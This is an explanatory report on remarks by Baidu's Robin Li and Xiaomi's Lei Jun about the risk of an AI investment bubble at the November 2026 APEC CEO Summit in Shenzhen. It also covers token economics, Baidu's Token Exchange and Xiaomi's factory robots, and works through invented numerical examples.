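# Chinese technology executives on the risk of an AI bubble at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

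## What was the Shenzhen summit, and what is an AI bubble?

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum in which 21 economies around the Pacific, including China, the United States, Japan and Russia, discuss trade and growth. The members call themselves economies rather than countries because Hong Kong and Taiwan belong too. Their agreements are not legally binding. The members produce 60.7 percent of world output, according to 央视新闻's *视频丨从一份议程单看亚太新机遇* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. *APEC CEO Summit shows why dialogue still beats barriers* (Liu and Li, 2026) cites Chinese government figures that put the members' total trade at $3.1 trillion in 1989, when APEC was founded, and about $26 trillion in 2025.

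The APEC CEO Summit is the forum's business meeting, held alongside the meeting of its members' presidents and prime ministers. It has taken place every year since 1996, according to Xinhua's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 kicks off in Shenzhen* (2026). The summit lets executives put their views to the leaders in person, while a separate body, the APEC Business Advisory Council, sends governments recommendations from companies.

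China hosted the 2026 summit on 17 and 18 November at the Qianhai International Convention Center in Shenzhen, the southern city where many Chinese technology companies have their headquarters. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, an official trade body, organised it. More than 2,000 people attended from all 21 member economies and 13 others, representing 115 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue. US companies formed the largest foreign group. Stan (2026), in *China’s tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit*, adds that more than 130 Shenzhen companies took part and that the leaders of 11 other economies were due to speak or join panels.

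The discussions began on the 17th, but China's president, Xi Jinping, gave his keynote at a formal opening ceremony on the 18th. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) listed large AI models among the region's achievements and called for deeper cooperation on AI. The executives' panels had ended before he spoke, so none of the panel remarks on AI was a reply to him.

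### The programme and the speakers

The first day had one "business dialogue" and seven panels, with more than 50 people on stage. Their subjects were connectivity, AI, sustainable development, a free trade area, the digital economy, the bay area around Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and the joint shift to digital and green industry. None of the eight sessions was about investment in AI or the returns on it. The organisers also meant the day to contribute to the Shenzhen Initiative, a joint document for the APEC leaders, which made it an unlikely setting for bad news about an industry. The executives talked about money in passing, during discussions about cooperation.

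Robin Li, the head of Baidu, appeared twice. He took part in the business dialogue with Robin Zeng of the battery maker CATL, Simon Trott of the mining company Rio Tinto and Suzanne Clark of the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the official programme cited in Global Times' *CATL, Baidu, Google and Boeing among global firms* (2026). He then joined the panel on "building an open and inclusive AI innovation ecosystem". "Open" here refers partly to open source, the practice of publishing software or AI models so that others can use and change them. In July, APEC's ministers for digital affairs and AI had put open source on their agenda for the first time, according to Xinhua's *APEC CEO 서밋, 오픈소스 AI·국경 간 결제 등 디지털 경제 협력 모색* (2026).

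The five speakers on the AI panel were Li, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, Michael Miebach of Mastercard, Mohamed Kande of the accounting firm PwC, and Liao Lin of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (东方财富网, *让人工智能更好惠及企业发展与民众生活*, 2026). 唐 (2026) reports in *聚焦APEC｜如何共同做大亚太AI合作蛋糕，工商大咖这样说* that the panel opened with each speaker summing up AI in 2026 with a superlative, and that Li used the phrase "AI bubble" in his answer.

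Lei Jun of Xiaomi spoke later that day, after the morning's business dialogue and AI panel. 证券时报's *记者手记：在深圳看见亚太合作的蓬勃脉动* (2026) reports that he arrived at about 2:30 p.m. for the panel on the digital economy. His fellow panellists ran Visa, the Chinese card network UnionPay, Deloitte and the Agricultural Bank of China.

Li Dongsheng of TCL sat on the panel about the Greater Bay Area, the official name for Hong Kong, Macao and nine neighbouring mainland cities including Shenzhen. Wit Display's *李东生出席2026年APEC工商领导人峰会* (2026) gives the fullest list of the panel's members. It is a good source for who was there, but it reads much like a company announcement, so it is less reliable for anything awkward they said.

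| Speaker | Company, and what it sells | Session on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Li (Li Yanhong) | Baidu: internet search and advertising, AI models, cloud computing | Business dialogue; AI |
| Robin Zeng (Zeng Yuqun) | CATL: batteries for electric cars and for storing power | Business dialogue |
| Wang Xingxing | Unitree: humanoid and four-legged robots | AI |
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi: phones, household appliances, electric cars | Digital economy |
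| Li Dongsheng | TCL: televisions, display panels, solar equipment | Greater Bay Area |
| Dong Mingzhu | Gree Electric: air conditioners and other appliances | Greater Bay Area |
| Zhou Jian | UBTech: humanoid robots | Greater Bay Area |
| Wang Chuanfu | BYD: electric cars and batteries | Sustainable development |

*聚焦APEC｜共绘新图景 共话新机遇* (潘, 高 and 陈, 2026) also quotes Fang Rong of ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, and Han Bicheng of BrainCo, which makes devices that link the brain to machines such as artificial hands.

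Two features of this list limit what can be concluded from the remarks. First, Robin Li and Lei Jun made the most similar comments about AI and money, but they were never on stage together, so readers can only infer any agreement between them from two separate conversations. Second, the list is not a balanced sample of the industry. Most of these companies make physical goods and use AI to design, build or run them, and only Baidu has a large business selling AI computing to others. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng) of Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging app, was in the hall on the 18th, but 看看新闻's *APEC工商领导人峰会，马化腾、王传福、王兴、雷军排排坐* (2026) does not name him among the executives who joined the panels.

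### Models, tokens, agents and applications

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its examples well. A large model is trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data, and companies can build many different products on it. For example, a chatbot and a program that checks contracts may run on the same model.

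Training the model costs a large sum before there is anything to sell. Running it then costs a little each time somebody uses it. Both require a great deal of electricity and specialised chips, which are housed by the thousand in data centres.

Companies measure and sell the use of a model in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 words come to about 1,300 tokens. Providers charge per million tokens, usually at a higher price for the model's output than for its input.

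An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using software or data along the way, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. Asked for a cheap flight, a chatbot may offer advice, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, compare prices and make the booking. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they take many steps and may reread their earlier work at each one. If an agent takes ten steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to its record of the job, and the model rereads the whole record every time, it processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000. That makes 55,000 tokens for a record of only 10,000. Providers often give a discount on text the model has already read, but the total still climbs quickly. The extra usage benefits sellers of tokens, but the agent's work has to cover the cost to buyers.

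Applications are products and services that use a model to do a job for a customer, such as checking contracts or spotting faults on a production line. The industry calls them the application layer because they sit on top of the models. This layer matters to any argument about a bubble because most of the money from outside the industry enters through it. A chip maker sells to a data centre, the data centre sells computing to a model company, and the model company sells tokens to the maker of an application. Unless somebody at the end of that chain pays for a useful result, the companies are passing investors' money to one another.

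### Three meanings of "bubble"

In an AI bubble, investment in AI or the share prices based on it rise higher than later earnings can justify, then fall sharply. Because the definition depends on later earnings, calling something a bubble before the fall is a forecast that nobody can yet confirm.

People also use the word for three different troubles, and an industry can have one of them without the others.

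The most familiar kind of bubble is overpriced shares. A share is a claim on a company's future profits. If a company earns 1 yuan per share and the share costs 100 yuan, the buyer would need a century to get the money back at today's profit, so the price makes sense only if profits grow a lot. If investors expect profits to grow tenfold and they only double, shareholders lose most of what they paid, even though the company has done well and its customers are happy. So when share prices fall, as those of AI companies did that November, investors have changed their minds about the future, but the fall is poor evidence of whether the products work.

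Overbuilt data centres are a different problem, one that hurts the builders and their lenders. Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on long-lived things like buildings and chips. If a data centre costs 10 billion yuan and its equipment stays useful for five years, it has to bring in 2 billion yuan a year on top of its electricity and wages to break even, and more if the owner borrowed the money. If the price of a token then halves, the owner must sell twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue. So a data centre can lose money even when demand for AI is growing fast, if that growth doesn't make up for both the added capacity and the falling prices.

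The term can also refer to AI products that don't make money. An application may cost more to run than customers will pay for it, or customers may cancel after a year because it has saved them nothing. Robin Li's remark on the AI panel was about applications, so it is closest to this meaning. Losses alone are weak evidence of a bubble, since most new businesses lose money at first. They become part of a bubble if the expected earnings never follow.

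These problems can cause one another. When applications don't make money, their makers buy fewer tokens, data centres sit idle, and the profits investors expected disappear. But one problem can also occur without the others. Share prices can fall because interest rates rise, even while the products keep making money. A data centre can also be full because its customers are start-ups that spend their investors' money and sell below cost, in which case high data-centre use hides the losses on products.

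A technology can succeed and still ruin its investors. In the late 1990s Global Crossing, a telecoms company based in Bermuda, borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable under the oceans, correctly betting that internet traffic would grow fast. But rivals laid cable on the same routes, and better equipment let each fibre carry many times more data, so the price of capacity collapsed while the company's debts stayed the same. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, owing about $12.4 billion. Its shareholders lost everything, and in 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for a controlling stake in the business, whose cables were still working.

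The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI chips age faster than cables, which should worry investors more. A cable from 1999 could still earn money for its new owner ten years later. Each new generation of chips does the same work with less electricity, so anyone who bought a half-empty data centre cheaply would have only a few years to fill it.

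## What did Robin Li say, and how does his argument work?

On the AI panel, Robin Li said the most urgent job in 2026 was to find the uses that really suit AI. The fullest account of his reasons is in 东方财富网's *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期 不解决可能变成泡沫 这是今年最紧迫的问题* (2026), a reprint of an article from the Shanghai news site The Paper. Li said that AI had improved very fast for more than three years and that the money going into it had multiplied. The price of computing and cloud services was climbing, and so was token consumption. Yet AI was spreading through the application layer more slowly than expected, and many companies that had adopted it saw no marked rise in revenue or profit. Unless that changed, he said, AI might turn into a bubble.

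Li spoke Chinese in one of his two sessions and English in the other, so some of the quotations in the press are translations. In AFP's *Le patron du géant chinois Baidu pointe le risque de «bulle»* (2026), he asks whether all the companies using AI are seeing their revenue and profits grow, and answers that most are not yet. The Paper has him saying "many" rather than "most", which is a much weaker claim. AFP quotes him directly, so its version is probably closer to what he said. Neither outlet reports a survey or a figure to support the claim.

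Li's warning is conditional. According to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, Li said that if the industry failed to fix the problem, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality". He also called AI an "inevitable trend". The headline of 凤凰网's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026) replaces "could become" with "is", although the article quotes him as an optimist who thinks there is plenty of demand for AI and that people need time to understand it.

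Li set no deadline either, so if profits are still flat in 2028, an optimist can reply that companies need another two years.

### The four layers

Earlier that morning, in the business dialogue, Li had described the industry structure behind this argument. He divided the AI industry into four layers (chips, cloud infrastructure, large models and applications), according to *AI应用带来合作机遇 亚太商界呼吁以信任应对风险* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网). Baidu sells products or services in all four layers.

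| Layer | What companies sell there | Main buyers | Baidu's own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Cloud companies, large model developers | Kunlunxin chips |
| Cloud infrastructure | Time on those chips, in data centres | Model developers, companies that run their own AI | Baidu AI Cloud |
| Large models | Tokens | Makers of applications, companies whose staff use AI | Ernie models |
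| Applications | A finished job, such as a taxi ride or a drafted report | Ordinary businesses and consumers | Apollo Go driverless taxis, the office agent Dazi |

Li thinks companies compete hardest in the lower layers. He calls this competition *juan*, Chinese slang for a contest in which everybody works harder and nobody gets ahead. In 财新网's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026), he supports this by noting that new models quickly replace old ones, companies are investing heavily in infrastructure, cloud rents have been rising, and many employers now buy their staff an allowance of tokens.

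The items on that list are evidence of different things. The turnover of models is a sign of fierce competition. Li had said five days earlier that in the first nine months of 2026 somebody released a new model almost every day, so a developer has very little time to earn back the cost of training one. Rising rents suggest a shortage. Rents fall when sellers compete on price, so the rise meant that cloud companies were racing to get capacity and customers were short of it. China doesn't seem to be full of empty data centres, at least not yet. The token allowances should worry sellers most, because employers buy them before anyone knows how staff will use them, and can stop just as easily.

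Li argues that the final value lies in applications because the other layers are worth something only once organisations put AI to use. His favourite example is the driverless car, which uses chips, cloud computing and models. He says it is about ten times safer than a human driver. Li has an interest in that figure because he heads a company that runs driverless taxis, but his economic argument doesn't depend on it.

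But Li conflates two claims. The first, that demand for the lower layers comes from applications, is close to true by definition. The second, that application makers will end up with most of the profit, doesn't follow from it. People bought personal computers in the 1990s to write letters and play games, but Intel, which sold the processor inside, was one of the industry's most profitable companies, while many software makers failed. Which companies keep the profit depends on how hard they are to replace. Li's bubble warning depends only on the claim about demand, so it could still be right even if chip makers keep earning more than anyone else.

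### How a disappointed customer becomes a bubble

In an invented example, a parcel company spends 10 million yuan a year on tokens. Half pays for an agent that its own programmers wrote to handle complaints about lost parcels, and half pays for staff allowances. The model company that sells the tokens spends 7 million yuan of this on renting computing, and the cloud company spends 4 million of that on new chips. The model company, the cloud company and the chip supplier together report 21 million yuan of revenue, although only 10 million came from outside the three.

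The agent saves the parcel company 6 million yuan in wages and refunds. Nobody can find any saving from the staff allowances. The company is therefore 4 million yuan worse off than it was without AI, and the finance director cancels the allowances.

| Millions of yuan, all invented | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel company's AI bill | 10 | 5 |
| What AI saves the parcel company | 6 | 6 |
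| Effect on its profit | −4 | +1 |
| Model company's revenue | 10 | 5 |
| Cloud company's revenue | 7 | 3.5 |
| Chip maker's revenue | 4 | 0 |

The last row matters most. The cloud company still owns the chips it bought in the first year, and half of them are now idle, so it has no reason to order more. The chip maker therefore loses its whole order even though the customer only halved its spending. If the cloud company borrowed to buy its chips, it must also keep making the repayments with half the revenue.

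One parcel company makes little difference to the market, but if thousands of companies go through the same exercise in the same year, chip sales collapse. By a bubble, Li means that the shares of every company whose price assumed growing chip sales would then collapse too.

The parcel company keeps the agent, and the agent works, just as Global Crossing's cables worked. So Li can call AI an inevitable trend and warn of a bubble without contradicting himself.

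Demand for chips is also coming to depend more on customers. In a speech on 12 November at Baidu World, his company's annual conference, Li said that most demand for AI chips used to come from training models, that running them now counts for as much, and that running them would be the main source of growth in the long term (魏 and 鲁, 2026, *百度要建AI新工厂*). A developer can pay for training with investors' money for years, but demand for running a model depends on people wanting its output and eventually paying for it.

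### Do flat profits mean a bubble?

Li's evidence is the weak point in his case. Even if he is right that most companies earn no more than they did before they adopted AI, they might keep buying it for at least two reasons.

The gains may simply be late. Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo, made this case to Li at Baidu World. He said he had recently visited many of the world's 500 largest companies, and that they agreed return on investment shouldn't be the main yardstick this early in a revolutionary technology, according to 中国商报's *百度推出大模型交易所 助力企业更好使用AI* (2026). Yang has a commercial interest in this view, because Lenovo sells the machines that AI runs on. But Li's favourite comparison supports him. Li told the summit that electric motors added little to economic output until factories had assembly lines. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York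 in 1882, and productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s.

Chips don't last that long, though. If the big gains come in 2040, they will come too late to pay for the chips that cloud companies bought in 2026. Yang's point is a defense of the technology, but it offers little reassurance to the people financing it now.

The other reason, which weakens Li's argument more, is that competition can pass the whole gain to customers. Imagine two parcel companies that each use AI to save 2 yuan on every delivery. One cuts its price by 2 yuan to win business, and the other has to follow. Both are back to their original profit, and their customers save 2 yuan a parcel. Neither company can now give up AI, because its costs would rise by 2 yuan a parcel and its rival's wouldn't. Profits are flat, but both companies keep buying tokens, so there is no bubble.

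This might reconcile two remarks Li made on the same day. He complained about missing profits, but he also said that combining AI and agents with data immediately improves efficiency in almost every setting. Both can be true if companies are passing their savings on.

So a company's earnings should be compared with what it would earn if it stopped using AI while its rivals carried on, not with what it earned last year. That figure can't be found in any set of accounts. Contract renewals after the trial budget has run out would be better evidence than customers' profits. In the invented example, the complaints agent would be renewed but the staff allowances would not.

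Li's test also leaves out consumers, which is odd because his best example of a valuable application is the driverless taxi. A passenger who pays for a ride puts outside money into the industry, even if no customer company becomes more profitable.

### What Li wants companies and governments to do

Li's main remedy is better applications. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that he wanted uses of AI that raise companies' revenue and profits. This advice is thin, since every company that has bought AI was already hoping for that. He was more specific about driverless taxis, where the obstacle is partly legal, and asked more governments to open their roads. Apollo Go is expanding in Dubai and testing in Hong Kong and in London, where it works with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft.

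According to The Paper, Li turned to how companies organise their work when the panel discussed how small and medium-sized companies could get started with AI. Early factory owners often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else as it was, and Li thinks most companies are doing the same with AI. In 凤凰网's *李彦宏警告AI泡沫风险* (2026), he puts organisation above the applications, almost as a fifth layer.

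His three principles are that companies should let people work across the boundaries of their job titles, write down what experienced staff know, and connect people and agents so that data flows through a whole process. The second principle matters when, for example, a clerk at the parcel company knows that one depot always scans its parcels a day late, so a "lost" parcel from there usually turns up the next day. Until somebody writes that down, the agent will keep paying refunds for parcels that were never lost.

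Baidu has tried this itself. 魏 and 鲁 report that over the past year the number of agents active inside the company on an average day grew from 5,000 to 37,000, and the number of tasks they completed each week grew from 84,000 to more than a million. Tasks grew faster than agents, so the average agent is completing more of them. But these figures measure activity, and Li's complaint about other companies is that they have plenty of AI activity and no extra profit. Baidu's own revenue had just fallen for the sixth quarter in a row. Falling advertising sales may be hiding a real gain from the reorganisation, but by the standard Li set in Shenzhen, Baidu hasn't yet shown that his remedy works.

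Li's proposals for governments suited the summit but did less to address the problem. He wanted policy to help economies that are far behind in AI catch up, and to keep the risks low without making them a reason for inaction. He also raised what he called the global circulation of tokens. Many countries have some computing power but lack the hardware and support to go with it, so he wanted the industry to match computing with customers across borders. These proposals could bring in new buyers, but they wouldn't make AI more profitable for them. If it isn't profitable, the new buyers will cancel, as other customers will.

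### The Token Exchange

In Shenzhen, Li also presented Baidu's Token Exchange, officially launched on 12 November, as a way to ease the global computing shortage by connecting token sellers with customers, 新浪财经 (2026) reported.

The exchange is a marketplace for access to AI models. Li compares it to a stock exchange, where good companies list and investors come to find them. He says it addresses a problem of trust. Many middlemen now resell access to other companies' models, and according to Li they take no responsibility for quality, speed or reliability. Customers also can't be sure they are getting the right model, because a dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one, and the answers might look much the same for weeks.

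According to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s New LLM Trading Platform Exceeds 50 Million Average Daily Calls* (2026), Baidu tests the ability, speed and availability of a supplier's model before it goes on sale, and compares its "fingerprint" with that of the genuine model. It then makes spot checks, monitors traffic in real time and gives each supplier a credit rating that buyers can see. In its first month the exchange attracted more than 100 suppliers and handled an average of 50 million requests and 700 billion tokens a day. That is about 14,000 tokens per request, or roughly 10,000 English words, which is more typical of agents than of people typing questions into a chatbot.

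The exchange seems unlikely to do much about a shortage of computing, because it trades tokens and adds no chips. At best it sends customers to suppliers with spare capacity, which helps a little if some data centres are full while others aren't.

The Token Exchange also does little for the application layer, where Li says the trouble is. In May, at Baidu's developer conference, he said that token consumption measures only the cost of computing and that agents represent the actual value, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026). By that reasoning, the exchange deals in costs rather than value. It could still help applications indirectly. If buyers waste less money on fakes and can compare prices, their bills will fall, and some applications that lose money today will become profitable.

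But cheaper tokens shift the loss from the customer to the company selling them, unless they attract enough new business to make up for it. Suppose competition on the exchange halved the price of tokens in the invented example. The parcel company could buy the same number of tokens for 5 million yuan and come out 1 million ahead. The model company would collect that 5 million while still paying 7 million to rent the same computing.

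The exchange also raises a question of fairness, because Baidu would be rating rivals of its own Ernie models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst who spoke to 中国商报, thought the exchange could make models cheaper and easier to choose, but said it still had to show that it could be impartial. He expected it to give Baidu more control over how customers reach AI models.

### What Baidu stands to gain

Li's argument is convenient for Baidu. He advises companies to reorganise around agents, and Baidu sells agents along with the models, cloud services and chips they run on. Baidu (2026) advertises these products as a "full-stack" line-up. Although Li was warning about a bubble, he ended the panel by urging everyone to start using the most advanced AI as early as possible.

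Baidu also has reason to hope that the lower layers won't decide which companies succeed, because its cloud business is less mature than Alibaba's and Tencent's. But Baidu is growing in those layers. EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026) reports that Baidu's revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose by 94 percent in the third quarter, while its AI-based marketing services shrank by 15 percent.

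That growth makes the warning more believable. Li told the summit that AI is turning companies like Baidu from owners of little equipment into owners of a lot of it. Such a company has much to lose if its customers decide that AI isn't worth the money, and no obvious reason to suggest this to them. Li could have sought more orders without mentioning a bubble, though he may have wanted to sell customers a solution to it.

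### What was new in Shenzhen

Li had already called an AI bubble inevitable in October 2024, when he compared AI with the internet boom of the 1990s at a *Harvard Business Review* conference. He expected the crash to clear away products that nobody needed and about 1 percent of the companies to survive and become huge. He was less blunt in Shenzhen, where he treated the bubble as something the industry could still avoid.

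Li had also emphasized applications before. At Baidu World in November 2025, he described the AI industry as an unhealthy pyramid, in which chip makers at the bottom took most of the money. He wanted to invert it, so that models created ten times the value of the chips and applications a hundred times. He also told companies there to build AI into their ordinary work, which Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* reports as "internalizing" it. By May 2026 he was saying that competition between models was giving way to competition between agents, according to TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026 CEO says AI is moving from model competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he complained that AI was spreading too slowly, which amounts to admitting that the pyramid had not been inverted.

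Li had also raised the puzzle about profits five days earlier, at Baidu World on 12 November. He asked why companies' token bills kept rising when their revenue and profits did not, and answered that they had installed new motors without redesigning the factory. Neither 魏 and 鲁 nor 中国商报 reports him mentioning a bubble there. He presented flat profits as a problem for customers that Baidu's products could solve.

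In Shenzhen, Li combined the two ideas, arguing that customers' flat profits endanger the companies that sell them AI. This also changed his account of where a bubble would come from. In 2024 he had blamed AI companies with nothing useful to sell, but by 2026 he was worried about ordinary businesses that had bought working AI and still weren't making money from it.

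## What did Lei Jun say about AI's costs and products?

According to the fullest account, National Business Daily's *小米雷军* (2026), Lei Jun opened his speech by saying that large models had improved very fast over the past four years and had greatly changed how people live and work, but that his peers in AI had many troubles and were very anxious. He said that investment in AI was huge, that companies could so far use it in very few settings, and that relatively few of them had achieved a "closed commercial loop" and made money.

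Chinese executives use that phrase for a product whose sales cover its costs, so it can continue without new money from investors. If a customer pays an AI company 10 yuan and running the model for that customer costs 8, the company has 2 yuan left. The loop closes only if these margins add up to cover the cost of training the model as well.

Lei said "relatively few" companies were making money, according to the longer quotation in 第一现场's *雷军谈AI走向物理世界必出伟大产品* (2026). Caixin shortened this to "very few", which is much harder to defend. Lei named no companies, gave no figures, and didn't say whether he was counting only the sellers of AI or their customers too.

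Lei was describing AI products that don't earn enough. He didn't predict a crash or ask anybody to invest less. Neither outlet quotes him using the word "bubble", nor does National Business Daily.

Much of the Chinese coverage was about Lei's nervousness. A viewer wrote on his page on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that he had seemed a little socially anxious. A Xiaomi customer service account replied that nerves were normal at such a big international event, and the exchange became the site's top trending topic, according to China Newsweek's *雷军，紧张了* (2026). The magazine guessed that Lei was nervous partly because he is used to presenting new phones to fans, and here he had to present a business not yet proven to be profitable.

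### No revolutionary phone or car

Lei asked what an AI phone or an AI car would be like, and said that in four years he hadn't seen a revolutionary, landmark product of either kind.

That is a high standard. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, nearly every phone maker dropped the keyboard within a few years. Phones have not changed in any comparable way since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People often use AI on their phones, but mostly through apps on phones they would have bought anyway, so the app's developer collects the subscription and the phone maker sells nothing extra. Lei was in effect asking whether AI gives people a reason to buy a new device.

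This is a fair test of Xiaomi but a poor test of AI as a whole, because an agent that writes software can earn a lot of money without anyone replacing their phone. By Lei's own account, Xiaomi hasn't passed it. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that HyperOS 4, the operating system that links its devices, had completed an AI upgrade across its whole range, as 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026) reported. Lei evidently doesn't count that as a revolution. His admission that the AI phone hasn't arrived is easy to believe, because he sells phones and cars and would benefit from saying that it had.

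### Great products by 2030

Lei was sure that great products would appear in these fields "in the next few years". He was more precise after the summit, in an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. 钱江视频's *雷军说面对AI能感受到焦虑* (2026) quotes him as expecting a disruptive moment within three or four years, or by late 2029 or 2030, in areas such as AI phones and humanoid robots. He didn't define "disruptive", and the wait he predicts is about as long as the four years in which he had seen nothing.

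He expected better because AI is moving into the physical world. He thinks embodied AI, which controls machines such as humanoid robots, will be an enormous industry, and that its *xiangxiangli* should exceed the car industry's. The word literally means "imagination", and Chinese investors use it for how big a business might one day become. His claim was therefore looser than a sales forecast, and he put no date on it.

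The world's carmakers build about 90 million vehicles a year. If the average vehicle sells for 150,000 yuan, annual sales are worth roughly 13.5 trillion yuan. If a humanoid robot sold for 100,000 yuan, manufacturers would have to sell 135 million a year to match that. Factories would soon run out of work for so many robots, so Lei's claim depends on households buying them too.

Xiaomi has tried this in a block of flats for its young employees. A robot on a wheeled base spent 32 minutes tidying three shared rooms and completed more than 50 small jobs, according to QbitAI's *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026), a detailed but very enthusiastic article. It swept crumbs off a table, straightened cushions and checked each room before leaving. At less than 40 seconds per job, it was quick enough to be useful. But an unfamiliar home would be a harder test, because Xiaomi's researchers had prepared the robot for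 this building. They had identified more than 20 skills that the flats required and trained it partly on recordings of people steering robots there by remote control.

The robot forecast was also relevant to the APEC audience. China makes most of the parts for humanoid robots, but some of the best joint sensors, precision gears and computing chips come from other economies in the region, according to China Newsweek. Lei told the summit that phones and cars need thousands of parts from a global supply chain, and that trust matters most in such cooperation, according to Beijing Daily's *雷军看好“AI＋终端”* (2026).

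### The unmanned factory and the "industrial agent"

Lei's first example of AI in the physical world was manufacturing. He said Xiaomi had used AI to improve every step in the factory and had "completed an unmanned factory". He didn't say which factory, how much it makes or how many people still maintain the machines. It almost certainly isn't the car plant, where Xiaomi compares its robots with human workers and has studied the movements of assembly line staff to design a robot hand. Xiaomi's highly automated phone factory is more likely.

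21st Century Business Herald's *雷军谈AI焦虑* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's next step is to turn the unmanned factory into an "industrial agent" that runs production, finds problems and improves itself. But National Business Daily quotes Lei as saying only that the company is thinking about whether this can be done.

Suppose a worn gripper starts to scratch phone screens. In an unmanned factory, a camera might detect the scratches and reject the phones, but an engineer would still have to find the cause. An industrial agent would trace the scratches to the gripper, reduce its pressure, check whether the scratches stopped, and keep the new setting if they did.

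The agent would save less in wages than the unmanned factory did, because the factory already runs without production workers. Most of the gain would have to come from fewer faulty phones and shorter stoppages. But if the agent traced a fault to the wrong machine, it might spoil thousands of phones before anyone noticed, so Xiaomi would probably want engineers to approve the larger changes, at least at first.

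### Eight hours in the car factory

Lei's other example was a humanoid robot that had recently been an "intern" in a Xiaomi factory. It could work a full eight hours and recharge itself twice, which he called outstanding.

QbitAI's account differs slightly because it describes two robots. They sorted side covers for the central console, which are long, soft strips of plastic, in the final assembly shop of Xiaomi's car factory. A driverless cart brought a box of covers, and the robots picked them out, turned round and pushed each one into a narrow slot in a metal rack. When one robot ran low on power, it walked to the charger and the other took over, so the station ran for eight hours without either robot working the whole time. If each recharged twice, a full battery lasts less than three hours.

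The covers are hard to handle because they bend and slip, and a small error jams them in the slot. An ordinary robot arm would stop until a person reset it. Xiaomi's robots detected the jam, pulled the cover out a little, changed the angle and tried again. A safety officer stood by all day and never had to help. This was an improvement on July, when *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026) reported that the robots still needed human intervention.

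Xiaomi published success rates for the earlier trials but not for the long one. The July figures come from 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*.

| 2026 | Job | Longest run reported | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Loading nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% |
| July | Loading nuts | Not given | 98% |
| July | Sorting console covers | 15 minutes, on video | 90% |
| November | Sorting console covers | 8 hours | Not given |

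Xiaomi says the robots' 98 percent success rate in July is one percentage point below that of its human workers, which means the robots fail twice as often. The nut station has to keep up with a line that produces a car every 76 seconds, or about 379 cars in eight hours. At 99 percent, workers would fail on about four of them. The robots would fail on about eight at their July rate and 37 at their March rate.

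Such a calculation isn't possible for the eight-hour run, because neither Gasgoo nor QbitAI gives an error rate, the time per cover or the cost of the robots. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robots met the station's needs for the day and calls the result an "initial validation". The robots may have become much more accurate since July, or they may still miss one cover in ten and succeed on the second try. In that case each mistake loses time, which viewers can't easily judge from the video because Xiaomi sped it up 10 to 100 times. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) also mentions doubts about how autonomous the robots in the video were.

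Even so, the test is an achievement. Elon Musk admitted in January that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, couldn't yet do useful production work in a factory. But sorting is one of the easier jobs in a car plant. IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) lists wiring and cabin assembly as jobs that humanoids are unlikely to master soon.

### Would the robot pass Lei's own test?

Lei complained that few companies make money from AI. It is unclear whether his own robot does, because Xiaomi hasn't published the robot's costs, but a hypothetical example shows what its profitability depends on.

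Say a robot costs 300,000 yuan and lasts three years. The sorting station needs two, which comes to 200,000 yuan a year. If they replace one worker who costs 120,000 yuan a year, Xiaomi loses 80,000. If they also work a second shift, they replace two workers and Xiaomi gains 40,000, before paying for repairs and electricity. If a safety officer has to watch them on every shift, they save no wages.

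The eight hours matter commercially because a robot that can work all day may also be able to work all night, which is its main advantage over a person. But Lei did not give the robot's accuracy or price, which matter just as much.

There is also no outside customer. QbitAI sees Xiaomi's ownership of the factory as a strength because the robot team gets production data that BMW, for example, would be reluctant to share with Figure, an American company testing humanoids in its plant. That data should help Xiaomi improve its robots faster. But Xiaomi makes the robots, uses them and evaluates their performance itself. Repeat orders from another carmaker would be much better evidence that the robots are worth the money.

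### What Xiaomi is spending

Xiaomi plans to spend heavily on AI despite Lei's worries about its cost. According to Gasgoo, the company spent 33.1 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, 37.8 percent more than the year before. It plans to spend more than 200 billion over the next five years, and has budgeted more than 60 billion for AI over the next three. The AI budget averages at least 20 billion yuan a year, about 60 percent of Xiaomi's total research and development spending in 2025.

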